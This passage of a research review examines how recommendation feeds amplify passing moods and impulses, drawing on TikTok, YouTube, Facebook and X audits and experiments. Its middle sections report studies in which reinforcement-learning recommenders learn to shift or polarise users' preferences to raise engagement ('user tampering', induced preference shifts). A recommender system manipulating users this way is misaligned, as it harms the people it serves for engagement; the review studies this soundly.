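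A passing state can shape later recommendations only if the feed responds before the state ends. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly TikTok's feed responds, using a sock-puppet audit in the summer of 2024. They ran 42 automated accounts, each programmed with an interest in gaming, food or both. Most of the accounts watched around 3,000 videos over about a week. A language model used each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched the account's interest. The account rewatched and liked matching videos and followed their creators, and it skipped the others after 5–10% of their length.

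| Interest | Average number of videos before amplification began | Share of all videos that matched the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

The researchers equate 200 videos with about an hour and a half of browsing. At that rate, amplification began after roughly half an hour for gaming and an hour for food, so a mood lasting one evening could change the feed. However, these accounts sent every strong signal available, while people in a low mood may do no more than linger on a video, so their feeds might respond more slowly.

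Even in the gaming condition, about a third of videos stayed off topic, which resembles a feedback loop that levels off more than the unlimited growth in the theoretical models. Baumann and colleagues also lacked a neutral comparison, because TikTok removed the accounts that had no interests. Their remaining accounts' interests never faded, so the experiment cannot show whether the feed would have recovered if they had.

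### How quickly a feed lets go

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of recovery on TikTok. The researchers first simulated an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching 25 videos and then watching every matching video among the next 200 in the feed. The topic filled 44.5% of the feed for cooking and betting and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and betting made up 1.5% each.

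The researchers then copied each account's viewing history from the feed onto several new accounts. This let them compare accounts with the same past that now behaved differently. In an initial test with cooking, they ran these accounts for another 200 videos:

| What the account did next | Share of cooking videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching cooking | 30.5% |
| Skipped every video | 16% |
| Watched cooking videos, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

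The accounts that skipped every video resemble the user on the fourth day of the toy example, because they treated cooking no differently from anything else. A system based on raw counts would not have reduced cooking's share in response. TikTok's feed did, so the simplest version of the loop does not describe TikTok. But recovery took time, because the 16% is an average over 200 videos, or about an hour and a half at Baumann and colleagues' rate, and is nearly twice the share that accounts without the interest received in the earlier phase.

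Real users might recover faster, because they would start watching something else and TikTok could recommend more of that. But they may not skip every cooking video within two seconds, as these accounts did, which could slow recovery. Someone whose low mood has lifted may still watch a sad video for a while before moving on.

Pressing "Not Interested" reduced cooking videos to a level the researchers could not distinguish from that of an account with no history. In 15 longer runs on the three topics, pressing the button usually worked better than skipping, though the researchers detected no difference in five runs. TikTok places the button in the share menu or behind a long press, so users may not know it exists.

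Kaplan and colleagues also tested what happens when the interest returns. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts started watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. They counted a relapse when the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more of the topic.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
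| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

These results could worry someone who is trying to give up betting, since a few lapses might bring the videos back. However, they do not show that TikTok's recommendations still drew on the old interest, because the experiment did not include a brand-new account for comparison at this stage. A new account that starts watching cooking videos also receives more of them, so the videos could have returned through ordinary personalisation starting afresh.

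YouTube's recommendations appear to adjust at two speeds when a person's viewing changes. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues had automated accounts replay the histories of real people who watched a lot of far-right videos, then switch to the history of someone with moderate tastes. Far-right recommendations essentially disappeared from the sidebar, which lists suggestions beside the current video, after about 30 videos from the moderate history, whether the account had previously watched 30 or 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history.

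The homepage recovered more slowly than the sidebar. Its average political slant became neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right recommendations remained after 90. Accounts with the longer history also took longer to recover. The difference between the sidebar and the homepage would be expected if the sidebar mostly follows the current video and the homepage relies more on a long-term profile. These results suggest that what someone watches on one bad evening would affect later recommendations less than a month of similar viewing.

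The same study looked at bursts, in which someone watched several far-right videos in quick succession. Afterwards, accounts that only followed YouTube's recommendations saw less partisan content than the real person went on to choose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst signals a change in the person and does not trigger escalation by the recommender. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube escalates a passing interest. However, the study compared the recommendations with what the person watched next, not with what YouTube would have recommended without the burst. A burst could have made the recommendations somewhat more partisan and still left them milder than the person's own choices.

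Political taste also changes more slowly than mood. The researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so a real user's feed could recover at a different speed if YouTube's software gives behaviour less weight as days pass.

Other audits also found that users can clear a topic if they make an effort. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had accounts watch 40 videos on a political or anti-religious topic and then try to get rid of it. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing on average 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage. But 44% of the American adults they surveyed did not know about the button. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) reports that watching videos that debunk conspiracy theories reduced misinformation in almost all cases.

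Some people stay away from an app to let its feed recover. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 12 participants described leaving an app or switching to another when its recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests. One found the unwanted recommendations weaker when he returned. This is only an anecdote, but the audits measured recovery in videos watched rather than in hours or days, the timescale on which moods pass.

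### Experiments on actual users

Kalimeris and colleagues also tested their ideas in a three-week experiment on Facebook users' video recommendations. They selected users who had seen a high share of borderline nudity, which Facebook permits. It made up more than 25% of the videos these users saw over a week. For half of the users, the researchers cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Each group had 37,000 people.

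The treated group saw progressively less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), the team's summary for a general audience, gives the increase as 2%. If the original ranking had maximised interactions, demoting these videos should have led to fewer interactions. The feed seems to have shown these users more borderline content than was good even for engagement.

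The experiment does not show how the feeds got that way. Some users may have had a lasting taste for the videos and others may have clicked out of curiosity for a few days, but the researchers did not distinguish between them. They also kept the demotion in place throughout, so they did not test whether the feeds would have corrected themselves without it.

A stronger test of persistence would change a feed briefly and then leave it alone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes such an experiment, run for about a week in 2022 on the Chinese short-video platform mentioned earlier. To encourage people to go to bed, the platform boosted short videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should sleep. Each user in the treatment group received at most one boosted video, and the researchers followed 100,000 people in each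 group.

The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by about 14% in the week it ran, and use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. The mix of recommendations also stayed different after the boost ended. For example, games had made up 3.92% of recommended videos, and that share rose by about 4% in relative terms, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks. For someone who receives 400 videos a day, this is less than one extra games video. The effect on some users was larger than this average, though, because the boost delivered a reminder to only about one in six people in the treatment group.

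The researchers' explanation is that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment for them to discover that they liked it. When those users responded to the boosted video, the system learned from their response and showed them related content. This is the loop from the toy example, except that a one-off boost by the platform started it instead of a mood. It suggests that a brief disturbance can have effects for weeks.

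But it is unclear whether the loop reinforced an impulse or revealed a real preference. The researchers favour the second explanation and describe the result as better matching. Yet the platform was learning from what people did late at night, when they are probably more tired and impulsive than usual, and late-night use, which the campaign was supposed to reduce, increased most. Nobody appears to have asked the users which explanation was right.

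The mechanism is also uncertain. Users played a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, so their own behaviour may have changed along with the feed. And if the whole effect came through people who saw a reminder because of the boost, a single clip of under thirty seconds nearly doubled their late-night use during the campaign, which is a lot to attribute to one clip.

A platform could also try to detect a passing state and respond to it. *Ephemeral State-Dependent Recommendation for Digital Content* reports a large randomised experiment on an e-book platform, which classified readers at the moment of choice as fixated on one type of book or foraging across several. Overall, recommending similar books to fixated readers and varied books to foraging readers worked best. The opposite worked better for readers with broad or changeable tastes.

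The experiment shows that a recommender can respond to a temporary state without adding it to a permanent profile. That would protect a user from the lasting effect in the toy example. But the researchers judged success by consumption and profit, and by those measures it was usually best to give a fixated reader more of the same. A video platform that used this method could detect a user's low mood, recommend sad videos until it passed, and then return to the user's ordinary feed.

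## Whether the feed changes the person

A feed can reinforce a passing tendency by showing someone more of what it led them to watch, or by strengthening the tendency itself. The audits of TikTok and YouTube could test only for the first effect. Testing for the second, a preference shift, requires studies of people.

In principle, a new account would show whether the feed had changed the person or only its recommendations. Suppose someone watches heartbreak videos for a month and then starts again on an account with no history. If they now seek out heartbreak videos there, the month changed them. If they react to the new account's videos as they would have before that month, only the recommendations had changed.

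### How exposure could change a taste

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, take three possible routes from psychology. The first is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, people saw repeated pictures of fictitious products, and each extra showing raised their rating of the product's shape by an average of 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. The paper models this as:

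new preference = old preference + γ × (item shown − old preference)

If γ is 0.01, each video closes 1% of the remaining gap between the person's taste and the video, so 100 similar videos close about 63% of the original gap.

The second route is operant conditioning, in which people go back to content that was better than they expected and avoid content that disappointed them. The third, hedonic adaptation, works against lasting change because pleasure returns towards a baseline. In one study, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into the song.

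Mere exposure suggests that the person watching heartbreak videos will come to like them more, while hedonic adaptation suggests that they will get bored. The underlying experiments were short, and Curmei and colleagues don't claim that their equations fit real recommenders, but they argue that a model is implausible if it predicts that people end up consuming almost only one type of content. That is a reason to doubt the models of unlimited preference amplification described earlier.

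### Why a system that plans ahead might change its users

A short-sighted ("myopic") recommender picks whatever the user is most likely to engage with now. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can instead maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations, and changing the user may increase that engagement.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of calm videos and 20% of angry ones, and each angry video they see raises their click rate for angry videos by one percentage point, up to a limit of 60% (these numbers are invented). A system that maximises immediate clicks shows only calm videos and gets 30 clicks from 100 videos. A system that shows only angry videos gets fewer clicks at first, about 2.5 from the first ten videos instead of 3, but it catches up after 21 videos and has about 52 clicks after 100. A system can find this second strategy by trial and error, without any concept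 of anger or preference, if it learns that showing angry videos now leads to more clicks later.

The strategy would increase total clicks even if the change in the user wore off overnight, because the user could get through 100 short videos in about 45 minutes. A system that maximises only immediate clicks can also shift people's tastes, but only by accident. If this user had started with a 31% click rate for angry videos, such a system would have shown them from the beginning and had the same effect.

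Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy either by getting better at predicting its users or by making them easier to predict. They call the incentive to make users easier to predict hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, however long it trained. Engineers may then not realise that the incentive exists, and a change to the training method can lead the system to act on it.

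One of their tests gives a learner two options in every round. The first yields half a point more than the second in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a whole point. A learner that maximises only its current score should always choose the first option, and the standard short-sighted learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many copies of the learner side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Many of these learners chose the second option, giving up the immediate half point for a higher score later, although each was still training on the current round alone.

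Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers built these shifts into the simulated users, so the experiment shows only that a different training method can enlarge them. They tried to prevent this by rotating learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner benefits from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

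*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines deliberate influence on users' opinions, which it calls "user tampering". Tampering is "learnable" if a system can influence users' opinions and would increase engagement by doing so. A system "exploits" it only if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

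In their simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Articles from the opposing side make users more partisan, and their click rate for their own side can rise to 75%. With left-wing users, the recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the series identifying their side. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, but their stronger partisanship then led to more clicks.

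This strategy could produce more clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the 75% limit, the recommender would get 1 click from those ten and 15 from twenty left-wing articles afterwards, for a total of 16. Showing thirty left-wing articles would get 12. But Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarise people, a rule they describe as greatly simplified. Their result shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy when one exists.

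### Estimating a shift before it happens

Ideally, a company would find out before releasing a new recommender whether it changes people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this and tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check.

Each simulated user has a preference, which is a direction on a circle, and each item has a direction too. The closer the two directions, the more the user gets from the item. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one, with

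chance of picking an item ∝ its share of the selection × e^(β × value of the item)

The number β sets how consistently users choose what they like. If two equally common items have values of 1 and 0, the user picks the one with the higher value 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. The researchers made β depend on the user's preference, so users with some tastes are more predictable and the recommender can satisfy them more reliably.

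To model how preferences then change, the researchers borrowed a theory from economics in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. Someone who expects the feed to be mostly football has a reason to start liking football, although the theory also assumes that they don't want to give up much enjoyment as judged by their current tastes. In this model, the recommender can change people's tastes because what it shows them now affects what they expect to see later.

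A real company could not see users' true preferences, so the researchers next estimated the shifts without them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records, each listing ten selections and the user's choices from them. The network predicts the user's next preference, and the formula above turns that into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it make a selection, then use the network to sample the user's choice. They add both to the user's history and repeat. Many such runs show how the user's preferences would probably change. In the simulation, these estimates were almost as good as those of a method that was given the exact rule for how preferences change.

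A forecast of how a user's preferences will shift doesn't show whether the shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues name some "safe" shifts, rather than defining bad ones, and flag recommenders that depart from them. Their two baselines are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. They take the items a user picked under the new recommender and calculate how much the user would have valued them under each baseline. The recommender scores badly if, for example, someone watches many gambling videos that they would have found worthless under the baselines.

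| Recommender | Value of the chosen items to the user at the time | Value by their initial preferences | Value by the preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users ended up choosing items that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction, but less far. Adding the penalty to the planner kept preferences much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but a company would be unlikely to agree, since the penalised planner got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one. It got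 about 8% less than the short-sighted recommender.

The method has a larger weakness for the question here. The network estimates whatever explains the user's immediate choices, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't capture long-term preferences. If a user is angry for an evening, the model records a preference for angry content. The method therefore can't distinguish a lasting change in taste from a transient bias, or either of them from a change that the user welcomes. For example, someone who discovers a love of opera through recommendations has also moved away from both baselines. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they write that this won't always be true in real settings.

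### How far ahead deployed systems plan

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally optimised for the short term, but that training them for long-term engagement was a growing trend, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that large platforms such as Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. This shows that the technique is in use outside the laboratory, but not that any platform's system has learned to change its users. Carroll and colleagues also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

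Platforms also differ in the time horizon they use for recommendations. X's published ranking score covers only responses to a single post, so that step has a short horizon, while the audio service described earlier uses a 60-day horizon.

A company can also introduce a longer horizon unintentionally. If it tests two short-sighted rankers for a month and keeps the one with higher total engagement, it will favour a ranker that happens to make people easier to engage. This resembles Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, except that managers do the selecting. The effect may be small, because a month-long test of two candidates is a much weaker search than thousands of rounds of automated training.

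### What experiments on political attitudes found

The simulations show that a feed could change people under certain assumptions. Most experiments on whether feeds actually do so have measured political attitudes.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) reports that this changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on several political attitudes over three months. These users also engaged less with the platforms. Related experiments on Facebook changed how much content people saw from like-minded sources, also without a detectable effect on their attitudes.

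The YouTube experiments tested the opposite change by making recommendations more partisan. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website built to look like YouTube. People watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. The more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. This is good evidence that one session rarely changes people's politics, but we can infer little from it about the effect of a year of similar sessions.

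*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,965 active American users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Some participants had used the ranked feed before and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

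| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Overall index of engagement | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | +4.7 percentage points | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 percentage points | −1.0 (not significant) |
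| Overall index of conservative attitudes | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 (not significant) |

People who switched to the ranked feed were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being, party identification or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party compared with one's own). The shift in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

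The comparison for switching the algorithm off had three times as many people as the one for switching it on, so a small sample doesn't explain why it found no effect. Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. The ranked feed showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those accounts. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so people keep seeing them after turning the algorithm off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who used the ranked one then had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feed than they would otherwise have had.

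The algorithm's influence could therefore persist without a lasting change in taste, because the list of followed accounts preserves it. A transient bias could have lasting effects in the same way. Someone who follows a furious commentator one evening will see that person's posts for months, in either kind of feed, unless they unfollow the account.

However, the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. The researchers had follow lists for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. In this group, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from everyone else, for example by caring more about control. The result held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar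 characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. They also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would have directly tested whether the new attitudes last.

The fourth experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), changed only one kind of content. It had 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's ranked feed, and a language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

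People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer flagged posts raised the rating by 2.1 points the day after the experiment, and seeing more of them lowered it by 2.5. The researchers equate this with about three years of change in American polarisation, which sounds large partly because the national average moves slowly. The confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The paper later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which reports a change of two points in either direction.

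### Why the results differ

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings towards the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect. Part of the reason is probably that the feed changed by different amounts. Piccardi and colleagues cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91%. Gauthier and colleagues switched people between X's ranked and chronological feeds, which changes hostile content far less. In the Twitter audit described earlier, the share of political tweets that were hostile to the other side was only eight percentage points lower in the chronological feed.

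Some outcomes also change more easily than others. Few people change party in seven weeks, but many have no firm opinion about a criminal investigation that is still in the news, and a series of posts could sway them. The X experiment would have shown no political effect if it had measured only party identification and polarisation.

Results also depend on the platform and period. Researchers studying Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 tested different algorithms on different users, during different news events. In 2023, X promoted conservative posts to people of every political leaning, which would push average opinion in one direction. A feed that showed everyone more of their own side's posts could move Democrats left and Republicans right, and these changes could cancel out in the average.

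Finally, all these experiments compare readers, so like the Twitter audit, they miss any effect of ranking on what people write. Clementson argues that people who post learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone.

Suppose 20% of posts would be angry if no platform ranked by engagement, but years of ranking have taught people to write angrier posts, so the share is now 40%. Suppose also that 45% of the posts a ranked feed selects are angry (these numbers are invented). An experiment comparing this feed with a chronological one, where 40% of posts are angry, would find an effect of 5 percentage points, when the full effect of ranking is 25. This is a reason not to treat a null result as proof that ranking is harmless. But this argument doesn't measure the effect, and Clementson's article is a commentary. To measure the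 effect on supply, researchers would have to vary the ranking for whole communities of people who read each other's posts.

### Moods while using a feed

Moods are closer to transient biases than political attitudes are. Piccardi and colleagues measured moods by inserting short surveys into the feed that asked people how angry or sad they felt on a scale from 0 to 100. Showing people fewer hostile posts reduced anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7, while showing them more raised anger by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4. Calmness and excitement did not change. A feed's ranking can therefore cause passing emotions as well as respond to them.

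A survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so the researchers infer that the effects were probably short-lived. That is plausible, but people in the survey were recalling how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the previous week, when the altered feed was still running, rather than reporting their mood at the time. They may have been unable to remember a difference of five points.

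To reinforce a mood, a feed would have to produce it, and the mood would have to lead people to more of the same content. In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) tested both effects in ordinary web browsing rather than feeds. In their first two studies, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days and 447 people browsed for a single half-hour. Software scored the text of the pages they visited for negativity. People with more symptoms of poor mental health visited more negative pages, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14. Those in a worse mood beforehand also chose more negative pages, and people who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards.

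In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned 102 people to read either two negative pages or two neutral ones, and the negative pages lowered their mood. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. People who had read the negative pages chose more negative material, by 0.44 standard deviations. Kelly and Sharot conclude that mood and browsing affect each other. The experiment is strong evidence that browsing affects mood, but weaker evidence that mood affects browsing, because someone who has just read about a disaster may look up more about it out of curiosity, whatever their mood.

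The loop also looks weak. In the second study, a mood one standard deviation lower went with pages about 0.10 standard deviations more negative, and pages one standard deviation more negative went with a mood about 0.09 standard deviations lower. The product of the two is less than 0.01, so a bad mood would feed back less than 1% of its own strength in one session. These are correlations, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that self-guided browsing would seldom keep a low mood going. A recommendation algorithm could strengthen the loop by supplying negative material the person would not have searched for. Kelly and Sharot raise this possibility but did not test it.

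In a fourth study, some people saw a label beside each search result showing whether the page tends to make readers feel better or worse. They chose fewer negative pages than people who saw the same results without labels, which suggests that people don't always want the negative pages they choose.

*Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is a longer study of what people see in apps, including social media. It collected a screenshot every five seconds from the phones of 145 adults for up to a year, and participants reported their symptoms every two weeks. When the content on someone's screen was more negative than usual for them, they tended to report more symptoms of depression at the next survey. People whose screens were more negative than other people's throughout the year were not more depressed. This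 pattern is what one would expect if passing states are involved.

The average relationship was small, though, and it varied greatly from person to person. If the individual relationships follow a normal distribution, Kelly and colleagues' figures imply that it was reversed for about four in ten people. The study is also correlational. A bad fortnight could make someone look at gloomier content and report more symptoms, with neither causing the other. And the screenshots include messages and web pages that no recommender chose.

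### From attitudes to impulses

Political attitudes can last for years, and most people endorse theirs on reflection, so they are not transient biases. The X experiment is therefore good evidence that a ranked feed can change people, but not that it strengthens their passing impulses. A feed could make someone more conservative without making them quicker to anger.

A direct test would measure how readily people react with anger or craving, assign them to different feeds for some months, then return them all to the same feed and measure them again. None of these experiments did that. The closest evidence comes from the *Digital Addiction* experiment, which found habit formation, the kind of preference shift critics have in mind. But it did not vary how the apps ranked content, so it cannot show how much of the habit comes from ranking.

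## What users and platforms can see of what is being reinforced

Part 4 of the claim is that neither users nor platforms can see what the system is reinforcing. If a feed strengthens someone's temper or cravings, the user or the platform would have to notice before they could try to correct it.

Someone who lingers on an angry video doesn't know whether the platform counted the pause, their reply or their return the next morning. They also don't know whether it inferred, for example, an interest in politics, in that commentator or in arguments generally. They never see the feed they would have had if they had scrolled past.

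Feeds also experiment with new topics, which makes it harder for users to tell what is being reinforced. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) used data from real users and automated accounts to estimate that 30% to 50% of a user's first thousand videos are based on interests TikTok has already identified. Many of the rest are experiments. A person who gets three videos about divorce therefore can't tell whether TikTok has inferred something about their marriage or is just testing the subject.

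Some platforms explain their recommendations through a button with a label such as "Why am I seeing this post?". In *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) write that these explanations don't always help people who want transparency. The studies they cite are about advertisements, so the evidence on ordinary posts is thinner. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* suggests more precise explanations, such as telling a user that they liked 20 sports videos out of the last 50 and that the platform therefore inferred an interest in sport. This would show the user what the platform inferred and from which behaviour, but not what the feed would otherwise have contained or whether most of the 20 likes came after midnight.

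Public disclosures have a similar gap. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommendation algorithms. Moehring and colleagues examined these disclosures in early 2025 and found that platforms listed the signals they used, but none gave the relative weights of its predictions or the metrics it used to judge its system. X has since published its weights, but these don't show users how the algorithm has changed their own feeds.

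### The act without the state behind it

A platform has a detailed log of users' behaviour and can run experiments to compare feeds, but the log records only their actions, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model an impulse and a preference can leave the same record. *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) includes examples from interviews with 15 people. One person had searched for adult products out of curiosity and then kept getting recommendations for them. Another watched horror during the day but hated being shown it at night.

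A platform could learn the second person's pattern from the time of day, but if they watch the horror videos at night anyway, their log will look like that of someone who likes horror at any hour.

Problems are even harder to spot when every post is harmless by itself. In an interview in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), Cornell doctoral student Cristiana Firullo said that Instagram kept showing her videos about food and exercise while she was struggling with an eating disorder. A moderator has no reason to remove a healthy smoothie recipe or an abdominal workout, but Firullo argues that a constant stream of them can hurt someone who is already obsessed with their weight. The platform sees only strong engagement, so it cannot tell whether that engagement comes from obsession or enjoyment.

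Suppose, for illustration, that diet videos harm a vulnerable viewer only once the viewer has seen ten in a day. Checking each video separately would miss the harm, so the platform would have to track daily totals and know which viewers are vulnerable. Firullo's account is a hypothesis based partly on her own experience, and she has not measured how often this happens. An eating disorder lasts too long to be a transient bias, although the urge to watch one more diet video may be one.

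Platforms can see some of the difference between engagement and preference. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, on posts that come close to breaking the site's rules. He wrote that people engage with them more "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Facebook had evidently asked its users and found a gap between what they engaged with and what they liked. Part 4 is therefore too strong as a statement about platforms. A company can know that its ranking favours posts many people dislike without knowing which of a particular user's clicks were impulsive.

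### How users try to steer

Many users try to correct their feeds without knowing exactly how the feeds work. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* is based on interviews with 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They often deliberately skipped a post quickly or clicked on one, expecting the system to treat this as a sign of what they wanted. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, and people used it mainly to make their feeds more varied or relevant.

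This can make the log more ambiguous. Someone tired of a feed full of cats might skip a cat video they would have enjoyed, and the platform would record the same skip as it would from someone who dislikes cats.

Some people also deliberately engage with content, or avoid engaging with it, to influence what other users see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had done this. For example, readers on TikTok have organised to promote books by marginalised authors. A like given for this reason may reflect neither an impulse nor what the person wants to watch. The sample is small, so the true share could be quite different, but the practice is probably not rare.

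Buttons such as "Not interested" are less ambiguous. In the YouTube audit by Liu and colleagues, this button removed most unwanted recommendations from the homepage, but nothing they tried significantly reduced them on the pages where videos play. Of the survey respondents who knew about the button, 82.8% had used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5. They thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, but in the audit "Not interested" did.

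An earlier Mozilla Foundation study, which Liu and colleagues summarise, is consistent with the users' view, as its participants generally found YouTube's controls ineffective. They used a browser extension with a "Stop Recommending" button that pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random, in the background. "Don't recommend channel" was best at preventing recommendations of similar videos. The two studies' results may differ because Liu and colleagues' automated accounts tried to remove a whole topic, while Mozilla's participants could object to any video and then keep watching others like it.

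People may also underrate the buttons because they never see what their feed would have been like without them. In the TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, pressing "Not Interested" removed most of the cooking videos, but about 10 in every 200 videos were still about cooking. A user sees those 10 but not the ones that were removed, and could easily conclude that TikTok has ignored the request. Kaplan and colleagues accept that a measurable effect can still fall short of what users expect.

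### How far ahead a user has to look

Shirali's model gives a formula for how much foresight a user needs to train a platform through behaviour alone. The formula can be applied to the listener described earlier, who wants calm music but is tempted by a favourite singer whose songs keep them listening for longer.

Suppose that the listener gets 10 units of benefit from accepting a calm recommendation and 8 from accepting the singer (the benefits are invented). Refusing the singer costs 8 units now. If the platform then switches to calm music, each later recommendation brings 2 units more than before. The listener breaks even after four more recommendations, so they have to care about at least five in total. The general formula is:

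horizon needed = benefit of calm music / (benefit of calm music − benefit of the singer)

In this case, the horizon is 10/(10 − 8) = 5. It would be 20 if the singer were worth 9.5, and 1.25 if the singer were worth 2. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, though the listener also has less to gain.

The formula applies to people with minority tastes. If enough listeners want calm music and would refuse the singer, the platform plays calm music from the start and none of them has to give anything up.

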